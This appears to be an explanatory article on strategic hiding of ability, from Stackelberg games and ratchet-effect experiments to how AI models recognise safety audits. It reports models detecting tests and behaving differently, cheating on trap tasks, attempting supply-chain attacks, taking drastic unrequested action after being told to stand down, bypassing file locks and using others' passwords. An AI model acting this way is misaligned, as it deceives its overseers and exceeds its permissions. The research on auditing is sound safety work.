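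### Faking a whole set of preferences

A buyer needs to misrepresent only one number. In a more general Stackelberg game, the follower can pretend to have entirely different payoffs.

Suppose a manager announces what share of a contractor's jobs will be hard. She gains 1 from each hard job the contractor does and nothing from easy ones. He gains 1 from an easy job, 0 from a hard one and 0.1 from working elsewhere. If the manager knew his payoffs, she would make 90% of the jobs hard, which is just good enough for him to stay. But if he consistently turns down any plan with more than 5% hard jobs, she will conclude that he can earn 0.95 elsewhere and settle for 5%. Her average payoff will then be 0.05 instead of 0.9, and his will be 0.95 instead of 0.1.

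This example is adapted from *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which proves that a follower can always compute the best payoffs to fake, or come arbitrarily close, in a reasonable time. Checking for inconsistent answers offers the leader little protection, because the follower can do just as well with answers that all fit one false set of payoffs as with arbitrary lies, which might fit none. The leader's protection is her *maximin payoff*, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does, and the higher it is, the less she has to lose. The manager's is zero, because the contractor can always leave.

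To choose the best lie, the follower has to know what the leader wants. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows that a patient follower can find this out by experimenting on the leader, which makes the follower a prober too. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who already knows what the leader wants can steer a leader who learns only from her own rewards, so that she ends up choosing what is best for her given his false responses.

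A leader can limit the damage by committing to a menu with a plan for each type, as the ranger did with her two patrols. If the two types of poacher are equally likely, a ranger who knew the type would earn an average of 0.25 a round. She would earn 0 if she trusted the poacher's behaviour or used the best single patrol against both types. With the menu from Gan and colleagues, which prevents the deception, she earns 0.2475, only 1% less than if she knew the type.

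The manager can't recover as much. Suppose she thinks a contractor's outside offer is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.95. If she sets terms to match the offer he appears to have, he will act as if he had the better offer whichever one he has, and she will earn 0.05. If she commits to 90% hard jobs for everyone, a contractor with the 0.1 offer accepts and one with the 0.95 offer leaves, so she earns 0.45 on average.

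Designing a good menu can also be difficult. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can come close to the best menu in every game if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists assume. The problem becomes manageable if the leader may choose at random among several plans for each type and considers only menus that make honesty the best choice for followers.

A follower's deception can help the leader too. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation. The leader then feels safe committing to cooperate, the follower cooperates to keep up the pretence, and both do better than if the follower had been honest.

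In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) instead have the leader make only small lies worthwhile, then use a learning method that tolerates small errors. One way to keep the lies small is to wait before acting on an answer. If the follower's discount factor is 0.9 and he can gain at most 1 a round, everything he could gain after a 50-round delay is worth, in total, at most about 0.05 to him now. He won't give up more than that to mislead the leader. The approach works for pricing, for classifying people who can alter their data and for security games like the ranger's.

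All these results concern what a follower could do in the worst case. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) looks at average cases and finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games.

### Learning without long-term commitment

Many probers can't promise how they will use an answer years later. Older models predict that such a prober will learn nothing if it and its target both care enough about the future. For example, when the discount factor is above one half, an employer who doesn't know a worker's cost keeps paying enough to satisfy the highest-cost type of worker.

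*Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017) shows that this can change if the value of the work rises and falls. Suppose a job costs a worker either 2 or 6, with 6 more likely. The job is worth 10 to the employer in good times and 4 in bad times. Times are bad now, but there is a 25% chance they will be good in the next period, which counts three times as much as this one.

If the low-cost worker keeps his cost secret, the employer will pay him 6 in good times, 4 more than his cost. That prospect is worth 3 × 25% × 4 = 3 to him now, so the employer can persuade him to reveal his cost by paying him 5 today. A high-cost worker would refuse 5, so a worker who accepts must have a low cost. The employer pays 5 for work worth 4, but the knowledge is worth 3 to her, so she gains 2 overall whenever the worker has a low cost.

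If the chance of good times were 50%, keeping the secret would be worth 6 to the low-cost worker, and the employer would have to pay him 8 to reveal it. A high-cost worker would also accept 8 and then turn down any low offers later, so the employer would learn nothing from the payment. The regulator's bonus failed for the same reason. If times were good now, the employer would rather pay 6 and have either type do the work. In this model, she learns the worker's type only in bad times, when future prospects are poor enough that the secret is worth little to him.

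Over time, an employer may learn a little in each bad spell and eventually pay every type of worker exactly its cost. Learning can also stop early, and the order of events can have permanent effects. If good times become permanent before the first bad spell, the employer never finds out who has a low cost. Acharya and Ortner note that the model fits evidence that workers become more productive after recessions and that recessions lower pay for years, though neither finding shows that employers were learning hidden costs.

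A few honest targets can also help. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, study a seller who can't commit to future prices and faces a mixture of strategic buyers and naive ones, who buy whenever the price is below their value. If every buyer is strategic and patient, and some may value the good at almost nothing, then in one equilibrium the seller gives it away every day. This is no longer an equilibrium once some buyers are naive. In a natural family of other equilibria, the seller earns a substantial share of what it could have earned with commitment, even if naive buyers are very rare.

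In a relationship of only two rounds, if most buyers are strategic, adding a few naive ones lowers the seller's income. A refusal becomes more believable as a sign of low value, and strategic buyers take advantage of this. The better result for the seller in long relationships also depends on which equilibrium the players reach. The same profitable outcomes are possible without any naive buyers, though some earlier theorists rejected them in favour of the equilibrium in which the seller learns nothing.

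### Choosing a remedy

To compare the remedies, suppose half of all buyers value a good at 0.8 and half at 0.3, and each deals with the seller for 100 rounds. In the tests below, the seller starts with a high price and drops it to 0.3 only if the buyer refuses throughout the test. The seller chooses the length of the test and the highest price that keep the 0.8 buyers honest.

| What the seller does | Average income per round |
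|---|---|
| Knows each buyer's value and charges it | 0.55 |
| Tests buyers with a discount factor of 0.9 for 27 rounds, at a price of 0.77 | 0.495 |
| Commits to a fixed price of 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Runs the best possible test on buyers who don't discount | 0.40 |
| Charges 0.3 because it can't commit and buyers reveal nothing | 0.30 |

When buyers don't discount the future, the seller earns 0.3 + 0.001*n* from a test of *n* rounds, so the best test lasts all 100 rounds and amounts to a fixed price of 0.8. Testing individuals for longer therefore works well only when they are impatient. Otherwise the seller should choose one good price and keep to it.

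A target's patience matters relative to the prober's, so a prober does better to look for cases where the target is in a hurry and the prober isn't, such as when the target is an advertiser promoting a film that opens this week. Shortening the relationship or making it likelier to end may make the target care less about the future, but it also leaves the prober less time to use what it learns. If both sides end up discounting the future equally, false dynamics return.

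Commitment improves every outcome in the table, but it is often hard to achieve. Laffont and Tirole point out that a government can't bind its successors, and that contracts can't cover every future event. A prober may have to hand the decision to someone else. Acharya and Ortner cite work showing that a principal can encourage disclosure by leaving the contracting to an independent third party. They also cite work in which competition for experienced workers weakens the ratchet effect.

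The seller can also learn from some buyers to set prices for others. As Amin and colleagues note, a buyer has no reason to lie if the seller's prices depend only on what earlier, different buyers did. In the example, a seller who didn't know the mix of buyers could learn this way that a fixed price of 0.8 earns more than 0.3. The seller still couldn't learn which buyer is which, and so would never earn more than 0.40.

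This remedy needs many separate targets who resemble one another. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, contrast eBay, where most people bid only occasionally, with advertising exchanges, where a few companies bid billions of times a day on behalf of many advertisers. eBay can treat past bids as fairly honest evidence about future bidders. On an exchange, the same companies keep bidding, so a company that bids low now can lower its later prices. Even if the exchange sets each company's terms using only the others' bids, a few large companies could gain by bidding low together.

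## How often people hide what they can do

In ratchet theory, an able target hides its ability whenever it would lose more later by revealing it than it gains now. People do this less consistently. In laboratory experiments, the share of able participants who held back has ranged from none to about 60%. The share depends largely on whether participants understand the game, whether the other side uses what it learns, and whether participants have an alternative to dealing with the other side.

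Workers were limiting their output long before economists had a theory of it. In 1931, Stanley Mathewson quoted an employee of a tyre factory where some workers had raised their earnings to 12 dollars a day. The company immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that it would never pay more than 7 dollars a day for the job, and made sure not to earn more than that. Such stories can't show how common hiding is, because nobody knows how much the workers could have produced. Experimenters can solve this by assigning each participant an ability, or by measuring what similar people do when they have no reason to hold back.

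### The first laboratory games

In *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs*, Chaudhuri (1998) ran the first such experiment and found little hiding. In each of two periods, a principal set an output quota and an agent chose how much to produce. Most agents showed in the first period whether they were highly productive, even though the principal could use this against them in the second.

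Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, suggest that the game was too complex and its abstract description made it harder to learn. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, point to the principals, who seldom set tougher quotas for agents who had revealed high productivity. If so, the agents lost little by showing their ability, whether or not they understood the game.

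David Cooper, John Kagel and colleagues (1999) made the game easier to follow by casting the players as central planners and factory managers. Participants chose only the factory's first output and the planner's later terms, the two choices that matter for hiding. Some were students and others managed real Chinese firms, and they played for sums that were large relative to their incomes. This time, participants running productive factories often produced less than would have earned them the most in the first period, to avoid a harder target in the second. But they took some time to learn what revealing their productivity would lead to.

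### When hiding pays

Charness and colleagues simplified the game further. Their 159 participants, mostly from French engineering and business schools, played either firms that rent out a food stand or talented workers who run it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce and always produced little.

In the first stage, a talented worker earned 35 points from high output and 22.5 from low output. The firm saw the output, then chose a low or a high rent for the second stage. The worker could then earn 70 points at the low rent but only 34 at the high one. Hiding therefore cost 12.5 points immediately and could save 36 later. In general, it pays when

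$$c < q\,(h_R - h_H)\,L$$

where *c* is the immediate cost of hiding, *q* is the chance of dealing with the prober again, and *L* is the loss from being given bad terms. The chance of getting those terms is *h*<sub>R</sub> after revealing one's ability and *h*<sub>H</sub> after hiding it. Firms in the basic game charged the high rent 92% of the time after high output and 12% of the time after low output, so hiding saved an average of 29 points for a cost of 12.5.

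Talented workers hid their ability 61% of the time. In practice rounds without a second stage, they had chosen low output only 4% of the time, so the prospect of the second stage caused the change. Of the 14 talented workers, nine hid nearly every time after a few rounds, four never hid, and one seemed to choose almost at random.

Charness and colleagues then added competition. In one version, each worker could choose between two firms in the second stage, and the new firm didn't know what the worker had produced for the old one. In another, each firm could choose between two workers. One can use the rents that firms set and the workers they chose to estimate what a talented worker would have earned by hiding or revealing their talent, and how much the firm learned from the first stage.

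| Version | Talented workers who hid | Points from hiding | Points from revealing | Firm's information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm per worker | 61% | 88 | 72 | 0.24 bits |
| Two firms per worker | 0% | 92 | 104 | 0.92 bits |
| Two workers per firm | 12% | 62 | 69 | 0.70 bits |

With two firms per worker, a firm that exploited what it knew about a worker's talent was likely to lose the worker. Talented workers left in all 48 cases where their old firm charged the high rent and its rival charged the low one. Most firms anticipated this, and only 30% charged the high rent after seeing high output. Talented workers received at least one offer at the low rent 97% of the time, so they could safely show their ability.

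Competition between workers also reduced hiding, though for a different reason. Firms still exploited talented workers, charging the high rent 94% of the time after high output. But after low output, they charged the high rent 46% of the time and approached the other worker first 37% of the time, so a worker who hid could still get a bad deal or lose the job to the other worker. One participant accounted for 11 of the 19 cases of hiding in this version.

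What a firm concludes from poor performance should therefore depend on the market. With one firm per worker, a worker who produced little had a 23% chance of being talented, down from 33% before the firm saw any output. With two workers per firm, the chance fell to 5%. The experiment kept the two possible rents the same in every version, and Charness and colleagues expect competition to reduce hiding even more where it can also change the rents.

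Morita and Mori (2020), in *A discount factor and the ratchet effect*, repeated the basic game with Japanese students and varied the chance of reaching the second stage. Talented workers hid their ability 37% of the time when the second stage was certain, 4% when the chance was 50%, and 5% when it was 20%. Only 10 to 14 people played talented workers in each version, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the drop is large.

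If firms always charged the high rent after high output and the low rent after low output, workers would gain by hiding their talent whenever the chance of a second stage was above 35%. Morita and Mori therefore expected hiding at 50% and were surprised not to find it. A possible explanation is that firms in the 50% version charged the high rent 72% of the time after high output and 20% of the time after low output. At those rates, hiding would have saved workers only about 9 points on average, less than the 12.5 they would have given up, so those who revealed their talent made the better choice, whether or not they had worked this out.

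### Judging workers one by one or as a group

Participants in these games chose an output by pressing a key. Cardella and Depew gave theirs a real job, stuffing fundraising letters into envelopes for the alumni association of Texas Tech University. The 229 participants worked for two periods of 10 minutes and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. In the baseline condition, the rate stayed the same in the second period. About three-quarters of these workers filled more than 29 envelopes in the first period, so Cardella and Depew used 29 as the threshold in three other conditions:

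- *Individual:* anyone who filled more than 29 in the first period earned only 10 cents per envelope in the second.
- *Group:* if at least four of seven workers filled more than 29, all seven had their rate cut to 10 cents.
- *Group with talk:* the group rule applied, but the seven workers first had three minutes to talk in private.

| Condition | Average output in first period | Workers at or below 29 | Estimated share of faster workers who held back |
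|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.6 | 24% | None |
| Individual | 29.4 | 71% | 62% |
| Group | 33.5 | 29% | 6% |
| Group with talk | 31.7 | 53% | 38% |

The last column assumes that the same share of people could have passed 29 in every condition. Under the individual rule, someone who could fill 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working at full speed throughout and $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first period. Many people clearly saw this, because 36% finished with exactly 28 or 29 envelopes, compared with 2% in the baseline. People who merely resented the rule, like the agents who cut their contributions when a principal imposed a minimum, would have no reason to stop so close to the threshold.

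Under the group rule, holding back makes a difference only if exactly three of the other six workers pass the threshold. If the others all work at full speed, there is about a 12% chance of this. The worker in the example would give up $1.20 by stopping at 29, for an expected gain of about 55 cents. Cardella and Depew attribute the lack of hiding to *free-riding*, which here means working at full speed and hoping that others will hold back. The published version, *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2018), also mentions the difficulty of coordinating.

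Talking helps the workers coordinate. If each of the others has a 53% chance of staying at or below 29, the chance that one worker's restraint matters rises to 31%, and its expected value rises to about 1.39 dollars, enough to cover what the worker gives up by holding back. The workers couldn't enforce an agreement, since each worked behind a screen and only the experimenter saw the counts. Nobody recorded the conversations, so we don't know what persuaded them.

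The evidence on talking is weaker than the evidence on the individual rule. Only seven groups talked, and the difference in average output between them and the baseline sessions fell just short of statistical significance, although the difference in medians was significant. Cardella and Depew note that a rule based on the group's total output would be harder to coordinate around than one that counts how many people pass a known threshold.

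Holding back also made the workers worse at the job. In the second period, those under the individual rule filled an average of 39.8 envelopes, compared with 44.6 in the baseline. Some of them were earning the lower rate, but this explains little of the gap. In a follow-up, 51 people who had no reason to hold back in the first period earned 10 cents per envelope in the second and still averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew conclude that the workers under the individual rule had missed out on practice, which lowered their later output by at least 9%. Rewarding poor performance on a test can therefore reduce the ability the test is meant to measure.

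### Tree planters and warehouse workers

People also hide what they can do in ordinary jobs. *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) describes an experiment at a tree-planting firm that pays piece rates based on the difficulty of the terrain. The firm committed to its rate on some terrain. On similar terrain, it started with a trial rate and told workers it would raise the rate if, after a few days, average productivity was lower than on the first terrain.

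Productivity was 20% to 40% lower where the firm hadn't committed. The reduction was smaller when workers had less time left to benefit from a higher rate, which fits with them holding back to get higher pay later. In a later study of 27 tree planters, Shearer (2022) found that they also slowed down when working fast could lead to a cut in the rate.

Warehouse workers behaved very differently in two much larger experiments. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) studied a firm that pays bonuses to people who collect goods for online orders, based on how fast they work relative to a target. In the first experiment, 1,294 new employees had the same targets in their fourth to sixth weeks. For about half of them, chosen at random, their own speed in those weeks would count for half of their target in the next three weeks.

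These workers slowed down by only 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Abeler and colleagues estimate that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5%. The workers did respond to money, since introducing the bonus had earlier raised output by about 12.5%. Experience made little difference. In a second experiment of 1,447 workers over 10 months, those whose speed helped set everyone's future targets slowed down by about 1%.

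To find out why, Abeler and colleagues invited workers from the warehouse to an online experiment, in which 430 people earned money by clicking a button. One group had a rule like the one in the warehouse, in which faster clicking raised the next target. For another group, the experimenters subtracted earnings in one period from earnings in the next. Under both rules, people could earn more by holding back. Workers averaged 440 clicks under the warehouse rule, about as many as people with a fixed target, but only 337 under the simpler rule.

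After the last period, participants described the best strategy for someone else who wanted to earn the most money. Under the simple rule, 44% mentioned a reason to go slower at first, and 19% did under the warehouse rule. People who did better on a short test of resisting obvious but wrong answers held back more under both rules. Those who held back online had also slowed down more in the warehouse, which suggests that the others had missed the incentive there too.

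Further experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, identified three features of the warehouse rule that obscured the incentive. The rule included random variation in the target, changed the rate at which workers would earn later instead of directly reducing their earnings, and described the consequences as targets instead of money.

This helps explain the earlier results. Abeler and colleagues point out that Chaudhuri's game resembled the warehouse rule, while Cooper's and Charness's games were closer to the simple rule. Cardella and Depew's workers knew the exact number of envelopes that would trigger a cut. Management experience apparently could not replace a clear rule, since Cooper's managers hid less than his students did.

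### What to find out about a target

A prober can estimate the terms of the inequality before deciding how much to trust a poor result. The cost of hiding, *c*, depends on what good performance earns immediately. The chance of dealing again, *q*, is low for a worker who is about to leave or could easily be replaced. *L* is small for a target that can take a better offer elsewhere, provided whoever makes that offer doesn't exploit the same information.

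The difference between *h*<sub>R</sub> and *h*<sub>H</sub> depends on the prober's habits, or on what the target believes about them. A target that has seen good results lead to tougher terms has more reason to hide what it can do than one that has only read a rule saying they might. In a study of 53 salespeople, Brahm and Poblete (2018) found that changes in sales quotas had less effect on those whose supervisors had previously raised quotas after every good performance. A prober should therefore consider how it and similar probers have treated previous targets.

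Even if a target would benefit from hiding what it can do, it may not realise this. To find out, the prober could ask the target what strategy it would recommend to someone else, as Abeler and colleagues did, but the question may alert the target to the possibility of hiding. Asking similar targets that the prober doesn't intend to test is safer. If the prober plans to judge several targets together, it also needs to know whether they can talk to each other.

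### Applying the results to AI agents

The same inequality applies to AI agents, but the shares of people who hid are a poor guide to how many AI agents would. A confusing rule kept most warehouse workers from holding back. It would protect less against an agent that can calculate each strategy's payoff, if the agent thinks to do so. But an agent may have no stake in what happens after its current task, in which case *L* is zero and it has no strategic reason to hide. The prober would need to know what the agent is trying to achieve and over how long a period.

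Group evaluation may also work less well on AI agents. It prevented most hiding in the envelope experiment because each worker decided separately and one person's restraint rarely mattered. Several copies of one AI model, given the same instructions, may all decide to hold back without communicating. A prober using group evaluation should therefore check that the agents decide differently from one another. It could measure hiding directly by having them play the food stand game with and without a second stage and comparing how often the talented workers choose low output.

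## Testing AI models that may recognise a test

An AI agent playing the food stand game might realise that it is in an experiment. It could then play the way it thinks the experimenter wants, and the prober would learn little about how the agent would act in a real job. AI developers face this problem when they test a model before releasing it. The prober is now often another AI model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing, a kind of stress test, among the company's methods, alongside fixed sets of tests and monitoring during training and use.

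### How an automated audit works

Many researchers use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An AI model called the *auditor* probes the *target*, which is the model under test, and a third model, the *judge*, scores what happened.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent respects limits on what it may change. The developer gives the auditor a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation to create. Here, the target needs to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. The auditor invents a project and a user, writes the instructions the target would normally receive from the company deploying it, and chooses which tools the target can use. Then, posing as the user, it asks the target for a new feature.

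The target opens some files and tries to edit one. None of these files exist, so the auditor makes up the tool results, writing plausible code for the target to read and an error message for the failed edit. The target might ask for permission, give up or look for a way around the restriction. The auditor chooses its next move based on the response. If the target gives up, for example, the auditor might have the user mention a deadline. Each probe depends on earlier responses, as in adaptive experimental design, but the auditor uses its own judgement instead of calculating information gains.

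The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else, and the target will have no memory of the first attempt. This would be very useful to a prober facing a grudger.

At the end, the judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how concerning the target's behaviour was and how openly the target suspected a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found that a judge agreed more closely with human readers when it scored one quality at a time than when it scored them all together.

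The auditor writes every result, so the target can't do any real damage and researchers can test behaviour that would be too dangerous to allow in reality. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used Petri to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software projects outside its assigned task. The model did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). However, the auditor has to invent a whole world and keep it consistent, and any slip may reveal to the target that it is being tested.

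### Knowing, saying and acting

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers need separate evidence of whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so, and whether it behaves differently, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it or mention it with no change in behaviour.

The evidence that models can recognise tests is strong. A 2025 paper by Joe Needham and others, cited by Ahlqvist and colleagues, found that large language models often can. In June 2026, the research group Neo Research found the same for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

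One measure of this ability is the *realism win rate*. Researchers show a model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, so random guessing would give 50%. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked copies of the target models to judge ordinary Petri audits, the win rate was 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, which means GPT-5.5 judged the real transcript more realistic in 99% of pairs. These results show what a model can do when it is asked to judge and is given a real conversation for comparison, neither of which happens during an audit.

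Models mention that they may be in a test much less often unprompted than when asked what a task is for. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 through simulated cybersecurity challenges that were designed to test its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it named a test of conduct 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer, so the share of runs in which Mythos 5 suspected a test of conduct while working was probably between these two figures.

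A model that rarely mentions being tested may still be able to recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that an early version of Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of testing than Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell tests from real use when asked.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. The models often carried on with a different number, in many cases the right one, without rechecking or mentioning the error. Depending on the model, this happened after 10% to 85% of the errors whose effects the researchers could trace. An automatic check that looked for repeated calculations missed these corrections. Similarly, a search for remarks about testing could miss evaluation awareness that a model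 doesn't mention.

A model may also suspect a test when there isn't one. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that models believed they were in a simulation. At that rate, models would wrongly suspect a test in 7,600 of every million real tasks.

### Changing what the target believes

To find out whether knowing about a test changes an agent's behaviour, researchers have to vary what the agent knows and keep the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this with agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

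This may explain an unexpected result from the same study. All six models handled such situations less well in evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For instance, an agent might continue despite a warning because it thinks the warning is part of a test of persistence. The people who faced an AI assessor similarly changed their answers to fit what they thought the AI valued. An agent with no stake in the result may still do this because it is trying to do what the task seems to require.

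In a smaller experiment, Peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

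These results don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked by revealing the objective. Peralice tested the line on only one task and calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the tasks designed as traps, but it did cheat on a programming task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't designed as a trap. If that pattern holds more widely, a low rate of cheating on obvious traps is weak evidence of what the model does elsewhere.

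Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish recognising a test of one's conduct from believing that one's surroundings are fake, which they call *simulation awareness*. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while a model that thinks nobody real can get hurt may behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, and tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32%. It's hard to tell from this how often it would do so if it believed the outsider was real.

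### Making the audit more realistic

If the target recognises audits by their flaws, the auditor can try to remove those flaws. Ahlqvist and colleagues used copies of the target to help with this. At each turn, the auditor drafts four possible next moves. A copy of the target criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the more realistic of the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts are compared in pairs, and the auditor uses the winner. The auditor therefore writes 12 drafts for every move.

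The researchers tried this on 149 seed instructions, with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor.

| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary audits | Realism win rate, refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

With the improvement, Sonnet 4.6 could pick out the audit in 74% of pairs instead of 90%. This is a fall from 0.53 to 0.17 bits of information about which transcript is the audit. The two strongest models could still pick out the audit in more than 90% of pairs.

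The refined audits reduced how often models voiced suspicion far more than they reduced models' ability to tell audits from real use. In another version of the experiment, with more rounds of criticism, Opus 4.7's average score for openly suspecting a test fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, but it could still pick out the audit in 89% of pairs, down from 97%. A researcher who looked only at what the model wrote would have wrongly concluded that it no longer recognised the audits.

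Making the audits more realistic also changed their results. Judges rated the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as more concerning in the refined audits, and GPT-5.5's behaviour as less concerning. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the ordinary audits asked outright for something harmful, as they tended to, but it went along more often when the refined audits placed the harm inside routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way after it had found wrongdoing and been bluntly ordered to stand down, with no one to turn to. The refined audits never created that situation. The scores therefore changed partly because the targets faced different situations, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much each target's awareness mattered.

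Pushing for realism can also make an audit stray from its purpose. A judge's rating of how closely the audits of GPT-5.5 followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating fell less for the other targets, and realism still improved in audits that stayed on topic.

The researchers also tried spending the same money on longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30 and several attempts at each scenario. The worst of these attempts revealed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits did, but even the most realistic had a win rate of only 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for refined audits of the same scenarios. Longer audits are therefore better for finding out the worst a target will do, unless it might be adjusting its behaviour for the test, in which case refined audits are more useful.

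A second technique replaces some of the invented world with real software. Coding agents normally run inside a program such as Claude Code, which gives them instructions and tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the target inside the real program and let the auditor supply the results. In 24 coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to distinguish from chance. Combining this technique with a version of the refinement method gave the highest win rate for every target, though only 9% for GPT-5.5.

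Some of the remaining signs of a test are unrelated to suspicious tasks. The researchers also started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, most of which involved nothing unusual, and compared each audit with the original. With either technique alone, the win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%. The tasks were the same, so the models must have detected something in how the auditor simulated the rest of each session.

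Refinement relies on copies of the target to report honestly what looks fake, which gives the target some influence over its own audit. This weakness matters more if targets are strategic. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of a model misusing this influence, but they didn't test for it.

### Continuing a real session

An auditor has less to invent if it starts from something real. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, take a recorded session between a person and a coding agent, cut it partway through, and have the auditor continue it. The method has five steps:

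1. Convert the recorded sessions to a common format.
2. Write a seed instruction for the behaviour of interest, with rules for judging it.
3. Have a model choose the point in each session where that situation could arise most naturally.
4. Let the auditor continue from there, imitating the user's tone and keeping to the facts of the project, while the target plays the agent.
5. Score only what the target does after the cut.

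The 900 audits combined 100 public sessions, three scenarios and three targets. In one scenario, a file that the target needs to edit is locked. In another, the target's password fails and a colleague's password is accessible. In the third, the user only asks questions, so the target has no reason to change anything.

To measure realism, a judge compared 90 of these audits with a separate set of 30 real sessions and found the audit more realistic in 42% of comparisons. The real sessions that the audits started from won 43%, so the baseline is 43% rather than 50%. When the auditor invented the same scenarios from scratch, it won only 29%. A scan of all 900 audits found no target that said outright it was in a test, and five that seemed unsure. One of the five, Kimi K3, said an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value". The same scan flagged one of the 100 real sessions.

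The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may have missed cues that the targets noticed, since it is a smaller model than one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated ordinary audits as more realistic than real conversations in 66% of pairs, while Opus 4.7 did so in only 3%. Each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts differed, but a researcher who used Haiku 4.5 to check audits of Opus 4.7 would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

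All the recorded sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the targets was a Claude model. This gave the targets another clue, which no comparison of transcripts would pick up. A target may notice that it didn't write the history it is continuing, and behave differently as a result. Lim and Neo point this out, but they scanned only for signs that the target suspected a test.

Even a realistic test can give results that are hard to interpret. Targets got around the lock on the file in 87% to 94% of audits, but an agent could reasonably take an unexplained lock for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing locked files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. Targets used the colleague's password in only 1% to 6% of audits, but in some of the others they never came across it, so those audits don't show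 whether they would have used it.

### How the auditor's materials change the result

Giving the auditor real code to draw on can make an invented scenario more convincing. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also changes how much bad behaviour an audit finds. They gave some auditors a real codebase and others transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The table shows the average scores for *reward hacking*, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Scores run from 1 to 10, and each average covers about 20 audits.

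| Auditor and target | No extra material | Real codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
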